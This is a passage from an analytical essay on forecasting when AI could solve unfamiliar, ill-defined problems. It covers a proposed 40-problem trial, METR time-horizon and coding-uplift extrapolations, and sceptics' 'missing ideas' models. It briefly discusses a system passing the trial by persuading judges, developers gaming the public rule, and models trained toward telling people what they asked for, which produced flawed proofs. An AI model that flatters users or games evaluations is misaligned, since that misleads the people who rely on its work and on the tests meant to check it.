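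A rule for the criterion has to settle who sets the problems, which people the system must match, who judges and what counts as a pass. It might read as follows:

1. Forty organisations, such as councils, hospitals and small firms, each submit a real difficulty that arose after the developer finished training the system. They describe it as they would to an adviser. Two specialists and an auditor with access to the training data must find no earlier solution that the system could adapt.
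2. For each problem, three professionals from the nearest field work for two weeks without AI. The system gets the same time and documents and the same chance to question the client, but no human help.
3. The client and two outside specialists read both plans without knowing who wrote them, and vote on which they would rather act on.
4. The system passes if its plan wins on at least 16 of the 40 problems.

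The pass mark is below half to allow for luck. A system exactly as good as the professionals would have a 50% chance of winning each vote and a 92% chance of winning at least 16. With a pass mark of 20, it would fail 44% of the time. A weaker system with a 25% chance of winning each vote would reach 16 about 3% of the time.

Even so, a system could pass without being able to solve unfamiliar, ill-defined problems. Once the rule was public, a developer could pay consultants to write fifty thousand exercises in which an organisation describes a vague problem and an adviser responds. None would contain a solution to any of the forty problems, so the auditor would find nothing to object to. But the system would have practised this type of problem thoroughly, and it might do no better than before on problems that took another form, such as a machine that behaved strangely or a colleague who had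 stopped answering emails.

A system could also pass by being persuasive. The judges read plans before anyone has carried them out, so they reward whatever looks sound on paper. A plan for the island with clear maps, confident cost estimates and a tactful section on the school could beat a better one by three engineers, even if the road it proposed would wash away in the second winter. Stricter marking would help only if the judges could spot the flaw, and they may have no more experience with an unfamiliar problem than the engineers do.

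A capable system could fail for the opposite reason. Suppose it works out that the council has asked the wrong question and should decide where people will live before it spends anything on transport. The judges vote for the professionals' plan because it offers the road and ferry options the client wanted, and it takes ten years for the system's advice to look obviously right. If the system loses enough of the forty problems this way, it fails.

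Waiting for results before voting would reduce both errors that come from judging on paper, but it would delay the verdict by years, and a storm or a change of government could still spoil a good plan. The council can carry out only one of the two plans, so the judges would never see how the other would have turned out.

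## Dating the event by extending a trend

A forecaster has to name a date long before anyone could hold such a trial. One way is to find something measurable that is already rising and calculate when it will reach the level that a proxy event requires. If the measure doubles every D months, then

months to wait = D × log₂(required level / present level)

where log₂ counts the doublings. Going from 5 to 40, for example, takes three. In 2026, forecasters mostly applied this to the length of software task that AI can complete and to the speed-up that AI gives programmers.

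### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

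A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour task, and its 80% time horizon is four hours.

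The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If unfamiliar problems make up most of the tasks that a model always fails, its horizon can keep growing without the model getting any better at them.

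### From 16 hours to a working month

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the doubling time at about seven months for models released between 2019 and 2024. In January 2026, METR used a larger set of tasks and got 4.3 months for models released since 2023. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives 3.6 months for METR's November update. These doubling times correspond to yearly growth factors of about 3.3, 7 and 10.

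A comparison over a longer period gives a similar doubling time. Lee puts GPT-4's horizon at four minutes in March 2023. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon therefore doubled 9.2 times in 42 months, or once every 4.6 months.

The newest values are the least certain, because METR ran out of tasks that were hard enough. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the ends of that interval are almost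 15 months of progress apart. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes much longer tasks. But Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates, and timing people on them would be very expensive, because a single attempt at a month-long task costs a month's pay and might fail.

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours in May 2026 to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. At four months each, that takes about 14 months, until July 2027. The old doubling time of seven months would give spring 2028. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour week in September and doubling every 3.6 months gives April 2027.

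So far, this kind of forecast has underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress looked faster, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours and the 80th percentile was 40. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly the 80th percentile months before the end of the year.

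### Whether the line stays straight

Many forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last. Someone who can run a six-month project can probably run a twelve-month one without much extra skill, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the horizon would be infinite.

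This would bring the forecast date of the first month-long horizon forward by only about six weeks, but it matters much more for distant targets. In its April forecast, the AI Futures Project listed Daniel Kokotajlo's requirement for Automated Coder (AC), the coding milestone from the last section, as an 80% horizon of one year. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Reaching one year from there takes nine doublings, or 36 months at a steady rate but only about 24 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. Kokotajlo had just cut his requirement from three years to one, which brings the date forward by only about six months at the steady rate.

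METR defends the steady rate by citing its 2025 study, in which an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. However, the comparison used AI models released up to March 2025, and curves that look alike over that period can diverge widely afterwards.

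The definition of the horizon also affects the trend's shape. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models' success rates with people's actual success rates instead of a fixed 50%. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so once a model's success rate falls no faster than theirs, there may be no task length at which people do better. The formula then produces absurd values such as the one in the title, which is over 800,000 years. Such a result mainly shows a problem with the measure, especially since better-paid human testers might have kept trying longer on the hard tasks.

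Others expect the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons* argues that tenfold annual growth will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. A company can increase a small budget item tenfold, but not one that already takes up half the budget. Faisal's figure of 3.6 months suggests that the slowdown had not begun by November.

Witkin objects that all the measurements rest on a small, unrepresentative group of human testers. METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long, because the testers were new to each project. If every time is twice what it should be, the true horizon is half as long as measured, but this delays the forecast by only one doubling time. An error that grows with task length distorts the forecast more. If METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but four times too long for 64-hour tasks, six measured doublings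 are really four, and a measured doubling time of four months is really six. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the study's main authors wrote that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are, but still stood by the core results.

### The same calculation for messier work

METR expects AI's time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work, so a month-long horizon on METR's tasks would not mean that AI could do a month of work in every job. Each factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings to make up. If AI's horizon on some kind of messy work is a hundred times shorter but also doubles every four months, AI will reach any given level there about 27 months later than on clean tasks. If it doubles every eight months instead, the delay will be longer for each higher level.

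OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough version of this calculation for real research. In March, its agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 46% of tasks of that length, so their 50% horizon was perhaps two and a half hours. They also completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the task length at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

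Going from two and a half hours to a working month takes about six doublings. At four months per doubling, agents would reach a working month in October 2028, and at seven months, in spring 2030. That is one to three years later than the mid-2027 date for METR's clean tasks. Naam's figures, which use an 80% success rate, show slower growth between June and October and would lengthen the delay. Messiness may not explain all of the delay, since OpenAI's researchers know their projects much better than METR's testers knew theirs. But the OpenAI tasks are more clearly defined than the island council's problem, because a researcher had decided that each one was worth doing before handing it over.

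### Extending the speed-up instead

The AI Futures Project relied on time horizons until August 2026, when it began giving most weight to another measure. Its forecasters were unsure what horizon AC would require, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagreed strongly about how much the doublings would speed up.

They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track uplift minus one, which is the extra speed, and assume that it grows exponentially:

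months to AC = D × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table varies these inputs using other figures the forecasters discuss.

| Uplift now | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Date of AC |
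|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | Spring 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The level required for AC has little effect on the date, which is an advantage over time horizons. Today's uplift has a large effect, especially when it is close to 1. The 1.04 figure is the low end of the range found in a METR study, which was 1.04 to 1.2. An uplift of 1.2 implies five times as much extra speed as 1.04 and brings AC forward by about a year.

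METR thinks its study underestimated the uplift, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is an average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo settled on 2 partly because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, and the figure for coding alone should be higher.

The doubling time comes mainly from the same surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 for one model and 4 for another released about seven months later. Based on those figures, the extra speed doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, out of respect for colleagues who thought progress felt slower.

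Programmers may well overestimate how much AI helps them. The forecasters reply, correctly, that this bias affects the doubling time only if it has been growing. If staff always report twice the real gain, for example, the reported gain still doubles when the real one does. But the estimate of today's uplift would be too high, and AC would come one doubling later than forecast. The bias may also have changed between the surveys. Their figures do not measure quite the same thing either, since 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and 4 is a geometric mean.

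Later polls show how much the forecast date can depend on such answers. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal votes that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Putting 12 into the formula with a five-month doubling time gives AC in February 2027. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

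Experiments avoid this problem, but METR's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 covered a single task and had no group working without AI, so it can't provide the uplift figure for the formula.

In the forecasters' full, more complicated model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and AI research speeds up as AI improves. The forecasters then adjust its results. Eli Lifland moves the dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead lowers the probability of AC by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. Halstead also suggests that AI systems' judgement and alignment (how far they do what people intend) could become the bottleneck. If these improve more slowly than technical skill, programmers will have to keep checking the AI's work, and the uplift trend may slow.

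### Revenue, and a faster autumn

A third method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters relate it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first reached AC. They expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, raising the guess tenfold moves the forecast date of AC about 15 months later. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing a company sets aside for customers, so it is an indirect guide to what AI can do.

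Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for AC. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results.

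The forecasters also compared events with their *AI 2027* scenario and found that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027.

The forecasts moved again in November, when METR reported on its investigation at Anthropic. Progress on the company's own index of capabilities had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that could replace a company's human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030.

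In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The cause of the acceleration is disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing doesn't explain it, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Naam adds that Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors, which is easier than moving ahead of them.

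The index is a bigger problem for ill-defined work. METR notes that its tasks are easy to verify and that it may exaggerate the real improvement. The 1.9 figure is therefore good evidence that AI is getting better at checkable tasks faster than before. It supports an earlier date for advising the island council only if that progress carries over to ill-defined work.

### From coding to everything else

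The 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027* dealt with this step openly. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic first estimated when AI would match the best human results on METR's RE-Bench tasks. They then listed the ways in which real programming at an AI company is harder and added time for each of these gaps. Real projects take longer and involve more code, for instance, and they provide much less feedback. The forecasters gave each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate, then shortened it to allow for AI speeding up research:

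date = RE-Bench date + (sum of the gaps) / (speed-up)

Ill-defined work affects the date mainly through the gap for poor feedback. The median estimates of this gap, given two sections earlier, ranged from three months for Jurkovic to 18.3 months for FutureSearch, whose 80% range went up to 58. Dividing by the speed-up of 1.7 gives a delay of two to eleven months at the medians, and almost three years at FutureSearch's upper end. But METR measured that speed-up on checkable tasks, and it may not apply to learning vague ones. Without the division, FutureSearch's upper end adds almost five years.

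FutureSearch expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors did, according to a page saved by Longterm Wiki. The model's result was December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than AC. Lifland also distrusted that result and chose 2030 to allow for difficulties that nobody had thought of. In August 2026, Lifland still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, but the November forecast of SAR in 2027 implies an earlier date.

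The newer model has no separate gap for poor feedback. After coding, it models research taste, or skill at choosing what to work on, mainly with two numbers. One is how much more progress a company would make if a top researcher chose its experiments instead of an average one. Lifland raised this from 3.7 to 4 times in August. The other is a slope that sets how quickly AI's taste improves as its general capability grows. Lifland raised it from 2.1 to 2.3, while Halstead uses 2.69 and Kokotajlo uses 3. With Kokotajlo's slope, AI's taste would improve by a given amount in about three quarters of the time it would take with Lifland's.

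Lifland made these changes because of an unpublished test by P-Zero Research. In its early results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks whose outcomes the testers could verify. The forecasting model then applies a single slope to all research taste, including the choice of questions whose value may not be clear for years. The newer forecasts therefore assume that taste improves as fast on ill-defined work as on verifiable tasks. If taste on ill-defined work improves half as fast as the slope implies, a stage that would have taken one year takes about two. It could take longer still, because weaker taste would also slow the research that was expected to accelerate progress.

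SAR would still be an expert in only one field, whereas Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would also have to advise the council well. In each simulation, Halstead limits the time from AC to TED-AI to two, five or ten years, or sets no limit, with equal probability. He chose these limits to allow for AI speeding up the production of computer chips, but they also restrict how far ill-defined work can lag behind coding. For example, half of the simulations rule out AI first giving good advice about the island eight years after it can replace programmers.

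## Dating the event by the ideas still missing

Forecasters who extrapolate trends assume that AI companies already have the ideas they need and only have to keep improving what they do. Some researchers think at least one essential idea is still missing. If they are right, a trend in coding speed or revenue is a poor guide to when AI will handle unfamiliar, ill-defined problems. A forecaster who takes this view has to estimate how many ideas are missing and how long each will take to find.

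### What the sceptics think is missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that people will first build general AI by combining several significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to search, probability distributions or gradient descent (adjusting a network's weights little by little to lower a penalty). On this view, such ideas come from rare, original thinkers, and often nobody can have one until somebody has had the one before it. Benson-Tilsen thought, without great confidence, that some of these ideas were still missing.

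Benson-Tilsen used this view to answer an argument from the researcher Carl Shulman. Companies were increasing the computing power behind AI about four times as fast as in most of the field's history. Shulman reasoned that they were moving quickly through the range of computing power that general AI might need, so it was unusually likely to arrive in any given year. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument holds only if companies are scaling up every necessary input. One such input, original thinking about intelligence, grows slowly because many new researchers work on variations of the same existing ideas.

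Fluent language models do little to change Benson-Tilsen's view. When a person talks sensibly about a branch of mathematics, we can infer that they would recognise the same structures elsewhere and could adapt them. Benson-Tilsen argues that we can't infer this about language models, because developers optimise them for short, easily scored tasks that are well covered by data. Long tasks with no clear score and few examples would reveal more about understanding, and they are close to what the two-part criterion requires.

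*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate between Benson-Tilsen and the researcher Abram Demski, gives the example of a child who forms the concept of a chair largely unaided and learns the word afterwards, whereas a language model gets the concept from people who already have it. A system that can't form concepts might combine roads, ferries and relocation grants in every possible way for the island council, but it would never arrive at the idea of a village built to move with its sandbank unless somebody had already written about one.

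Thane Ruthenis was more confident than Benson-Tilsen that current methods would fall short, but expected a shorter wait. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis argues that a model can solve only problems whose solutions are in its training data, or problems very close to those. People overestimate how far models generalise, on this view, because they don't know how many solutions the data contains. For Ruthenis, real agency means staying on target after a task has grown much more complex than any memorised template. Ruthenis guessed that the few remaining insights would take 5 to 15 years, and that the decisive one might be only a slight change to existing designs.

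By September 2025, after using the leading models for mathematics and coding, Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models would not grow into general AI. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis compares the industry to Cyc, a project that spent about $200 million and 2,000 person-years entering knowledge by hand. Cyc's builders hoped it would start learning for itself once it knew enough. Ruthenis thinks AI companies are doing the same thing when they pay experts for worked examples. In both cases, Ruthenis argues, the system gets better at imitating general intelligence as it grows, but never contains the algorithms that produce it.

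The same comment gives about a 20% chance that language models will transform the world anyway, because a sufficiently large imitation might be enough. An imitation that reliably gave the council good advice would meet the criterion, which concerns the problems a system can solve and not how it works inside.

Other writers name a specific missing ability. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, named continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Nesov thought the models of 2025 were clearly not general without it, but that adding it probably wouldn't require larger models. Nobody knew how hard it would be to add, since researchers had only begun to treat it as a major obstacle that year. Aschieri's *What Is Creativity?* points to concept formation instead. It says the models of mid-2026 have abundant "analytic" intelligence, which solves problems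 by modifying known concepts, but asks whether they have "synthetic" intelligence, which creates new concepts that are worth having in their own right.

### From missing ideas to a date

In 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave general AI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. These admittedly rough guesses concern a more powerful system than the criterion describes, one that affects the world as profoundly as humanity has. A system could give the island council good advice long before it could have that much effect.

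To turn such guesses into a model, Benson-Tilsen would start with Erlang distributions, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic. Suppose general AI needs k more ideas, which researchers find one after another. Each takes m years on average, and its chance of turning up next month doesn't depend on how long people have already been looking. The chance that they find all k within t years is

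P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t/m) × [1 + t/m + (t/m)²/2! + … + (t/m)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The part after the minus sign is the chance that they have found fewer than k ideas by then. With an average of five years per idea, the formula gives these waits:

| Ideas missing | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 11.5 years | 55% |
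| 3 | 5.5 years | 13 years | 27 years | 5% |
| 6 | 16 years | 28 years | 46 years | Under 0.1% |

Since nobody knows k, the number of missing ideas, Benson-Tilsen suggests using a mixture, giving each possible k a probability and averaging the results. Giving one, three and six ideas equal weight produces a median of about 13.5 years, almost the same as for three ideas alone, but the 10th percentile falls to less than two years and the 90th rises to 36. The mixture also gives a 20% chance of success within four years, nearly all of it from the case where only one idea is missing. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends mostly on the probability that researchers need at most one more idea, and hardly at all on whether the alternative is three or six.

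The last step is to adjust the result for how many people will be doing original AI research. If twice as many people found ideas twice as fast, every wait in the table would halve. Benson-Tilsen doubts they would, because extra people barely speed up the sequence when each idea depends on the one before.

Nobody can observe either k or m. Estimating a rate from the history of AI requires deciding which past ideas count. Demski points to two big changes in how companies train language models: learning from human feedback, which arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022, and the training behind reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024. That is roughly one every two years. But Benson-Tilsen has in mind ideas that most researchers never have. If three ideas are missing, the median wait is just over five years at two years per idea, and about 53 years at twenty years per idea.

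Different combinations of how many ideas are missing and how long each takes can produce the same forecast date. Benson-Tilsen's median was 52 years away in 2023. Three ideas averaging about 19.5 years each would give that median, and eleven averaging five years each would give nearly the same one. The chance of getting all the ideas within twelve and a half years is about 3% with three hard ideas, but less than 0.01% with eleven easier ones. The stated 3% to 10% seems to fit a few hard ideas better, though Benson-Tilsen had raised it to allow for being wrong about the whole approach.

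The method also assumes that progress comes in large steps. A commenter on *A Bear Case* disputed this, citing a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the training time fifteenfold through 21 innovations, which touched nearly every part of the system. If general AI needed three ideas that took 15 years in total on average, the 10th and 90th percentiles would be 5.5 and 27 years. With 21 smaller ideas and the same average total, they would be 11 and 19 years, because lucky and unlucky delays would mostly cancel out. The forecast would then begin to resemble a trend line.

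Ruthenis replied that inventors didn't create the car by improving carriages and breeding better horses, and that the best technology for a job often comes from a line of work that few people were following. On that view, the contest shows how quickly small steps can make an existing kind of model cheaper to train, but it doesn't show that such steps lead to a different kind of model.

### Obstacles that gave way

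At a live debate before the written one, an audience member argued that Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, but should expect other shortcomings that nobody had thought of yet. Demski answered that companies don't need to foresee them, because when an attempt to build a more capable system fails, they can look at what went wrong and try again. This is a good reason to expect eventual success, but it doesn't help to date it, since the number of attempts needed is as unknown as k.

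Demski's evidence against a fundamental barrier came partly from the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, the models roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen objected that this was much worse than current models. Demski replied that the budgets had been small, and that if models could only memorise where people generalise, they should not have reached even GPT-2's level on so little text. The result weakens the claim that these networks can never learn efficiently, but it doesn't show whether they can match today's best models on so little text.

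Supposed obstacles have also disappeared quickly. In July 2025, Demski reported that models explained textbook category theory well but made basic mistakes when asked to apply it in a slightly new way. Their proofs of new theorems typically contained a hidden step that assumed the conclusion. Demski suspected that training had pushed the models too far toward giving people what they asked for, a problem developers could correct without a new theory of intelligence.

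The same month, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Willison (2025) quotes his list of likely obstacles to high-quality research, which included long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Litt added that some or all of them might be solved soon, and the AI proof came sixteen months later.

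In August 2026, Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* still described AI's mathematical advances as generally either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. Anthropic had by then published an attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis. The November proof is not a counterexample, though it may rely only on known techniques.

This record shows that experts are poor at telling which obstacles require a new idea. But it doesn't show that these obstacles were overcome without new ideas, because companies keep most of their methods secret. For example, letting models keep their earlier reasoning explains part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores over the summer of 2026, but outsiders don't know what else the developers changed. If a company found one of the missing ideas that summer and told no one, k is now smaller, but outsiders have seen only better scores.

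Benson-Tilsen had already answered a version of this argument. Somebody has to know how to build general AI, just as somebody has to know how to build a bridge that holds weight. So even if the last obstacles have gone, it doesn't follow that general AI could arrive at any time, as people often say. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that animal breeders succeed without understanding how their animals work. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose among creatures evolution has already refined, and that AI developers have no such stock of minds to select from.

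Pretraining may give a model many human habits of thought, because the model learns from a large part of everything people have written. Reinforcement learning can then select among those habits. Benson-Tilsen doubts that the important ones are in the text, because mathematicians seldom write down their false starts and discarded ideas. Demski expects models to pick up enough of them, and both recognised that their disagreement depended partly on this question. RLVR weakens Benson-Tilsen's objection for checkable tasks, because the model produces its own false starts and learns from them, but it helps much less where no program can recognise a false start.

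### If AI speeds up the search

All the waits so far assume a constant rate of discovery, but AI might help to find the missing ideas. Demski thinks the main bottleneck in AI research has been turning ideas into working systems. A professor may have an idea that takes several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could build it in a few weeks, even without being creative itself, people could test every neglected idea in the literature, combine the good ones, and learn from failures much sooner.

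Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI will speed up the research that matters, but doubts it will do so by much more than a factor of two. The missing ideas come from deep context and long struggle, and more spare time doesn't produce proportionally more of them. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that the leading companies are looking for these ideas: "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" The same objection applies to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, since the company's index of capabilities may have little to do with the missing ideas.

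The disagreement is over how researchers spend the years between one idea and the next. If building and testing take four years out of five and thinking takes one, and AI makes building and testing ten times as fast, the average gap between ideas shrinks from five years to 1.4, and the median wait for three ideas drops from 13 years to under four. If thinking takes four of the five years instead, the gap shrinks only to 4.1 years and the median wait is still 11. Doubling the rate of new ideas, as Benson-Tilsen would allow, gives a median wait of just under seven years.

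The rate could also fall. Demski expects cost to prevent companies from increasing their computing power at the current pace beyond about 2030, or perhaps 2028. If very powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any later year drops sharply. This is why Demski's forecast was concentrated in the next few years, while Benson-Tilsen's was spread over decades.

During the debate, Demski's probability of such AI by 2030 fell from between 50% and 60% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen gave the companies' existing work less than a 4% chance of producing it by then. In 2026, Redwood Research almost doubled its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15%. But the very large software tasks that prompted this change need little "novel ideation", so they provide little evidence about the part of the work that the sceptics think is missing.

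### The tests they set in advance

Benson-Tilsen warns that when a model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought, but miss a second update: they should also consider that the task needed less general intelligence than they assumed. Demski worries that this reasoning lets sceptics redefine creativity as whatever AI can't yet do. Both concerns are reasonable, and stating tests in advance helps address them. The sceptics proposed several such tests, though Benson-Tilsen did so reluctantly, arguing that people rightly rely on many judgements they couldn't turn into a bet, such as whether a defendant acted on purpose.

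| What would count | Who said so | Evidence by December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI produces many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones | Benson-Tilsen | Proofs of famous conjectures, but no comparable record of concepts | Not met |
| AI does insightful science on its own | Benson-Tilsen | An unaided solution to a famous mathematical problem, but weak results in open-ended research | Disputed |
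| A model matches those of about 2025 with at least 300 times less training data | Benson-Tilsen | GPT-2's level on human amounts of text | Not met, as far as outsiders know |
| Mathematics is "solved" | Ruthenis | AI settles some of the most famous open problems | Partly met |
| AI handles realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours | A commenter on the debate | About 40 hours on METR's tasks, but less than 8 on OpenAI's research tasks | Met on clean tasks |

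The mathematics result weakens the sceptics' forecasts most. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics, and wrote that if it did, the other predictions might no longer hold. AI hasn't literally solved mathematics, since many conjectures remain open. But the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models lose track of a task once it goes beyond their templates. Guidance from Levent Alpöge and a program that rejected every invalid step helped Claude stay on track, and a system working alone on an ill-defined problem would have neither.

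Ruthenis also predicted that GPT-6 would bring only subtle conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps". The model OpenAI released under that name learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people and roughly doubled the length of software tasks that AI could complete. Ruthenis had expected the improvement to come mainly from much more pretraining, so the failed prediction counts more against the pace of progress Ruthenis expected than against the view that pretraining alone has limits. The prediction that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond easily checked subjects has been more accurate, although small experiments have found some carry-over to open-ended conversation.

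The commenter who set the software test considered agency a better measure than creativity, and promised to put the chance of short timelines at 75% or more once models showed competent agency. The commenter's main example of weak agency was that Claude ran a vending machine business worse than a high school student would. Models' balances in simulations of such a business have since grown about tenfold, but the real shop and café run by AI were still losing money in July.

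Cotra thought in early 2026 that agents could already handle some software tasks of more than a hundred hours, but doubted whether the time horizon still means much at that length. Unlike a one-hour debugging job, a project that takes weeks can usefully be divided among several people. An agent that completes such a project may therefore have done many short tasks well, without the sustained sense of direction the commenter had in mind. The commenter had also specified "realistic" tasks, and in October agents still couldn't complete most of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided.

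The science test is disputed because it doesn't define "insightful" or "on its own". Litt discusses the unit distance problem with Lisha Li in *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (September 2026) and considers AI's autonomous solution impressive. Benson-Tilsen might answer that the problem was highly "algebraic", meaning that solving it mostly involved manipulating concepts one already has. Two teams of AI researchers rejected the papers that agents had written on the teams' own open research questions. OpenAI's staff credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind its autumn models.

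Litt's opinion is also the best available evidence on new concepts. In an earlier interview, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt said that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. By September 2026, before the autumn's biggest proofs, Litt had been impressed by several results but still found models weak at building theories and identifying the right questions. A concept's value can take years to show, so AI could pass this test well before anyone knows it.

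The data test should be quicker to settle, because it compares two numbers. Benson-Tilsen later said that the factor should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000, and restated the limit as ten times the number of books a well-read person reads by age 40. For someone who reads 50 books a year for 30 years, that limit is 15,000 books, or around 1.5 billion words, whereas leading models learn from trillions. A developer could cheat by training a small model on the internal states of a large one, which Benson-Tilsen would not accept. But companies may attempt an honest version for commercial reasons. Demski expects them to turn to methods like BabyLM's when they run short of new text.

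## Combining the methods and revising the forecast

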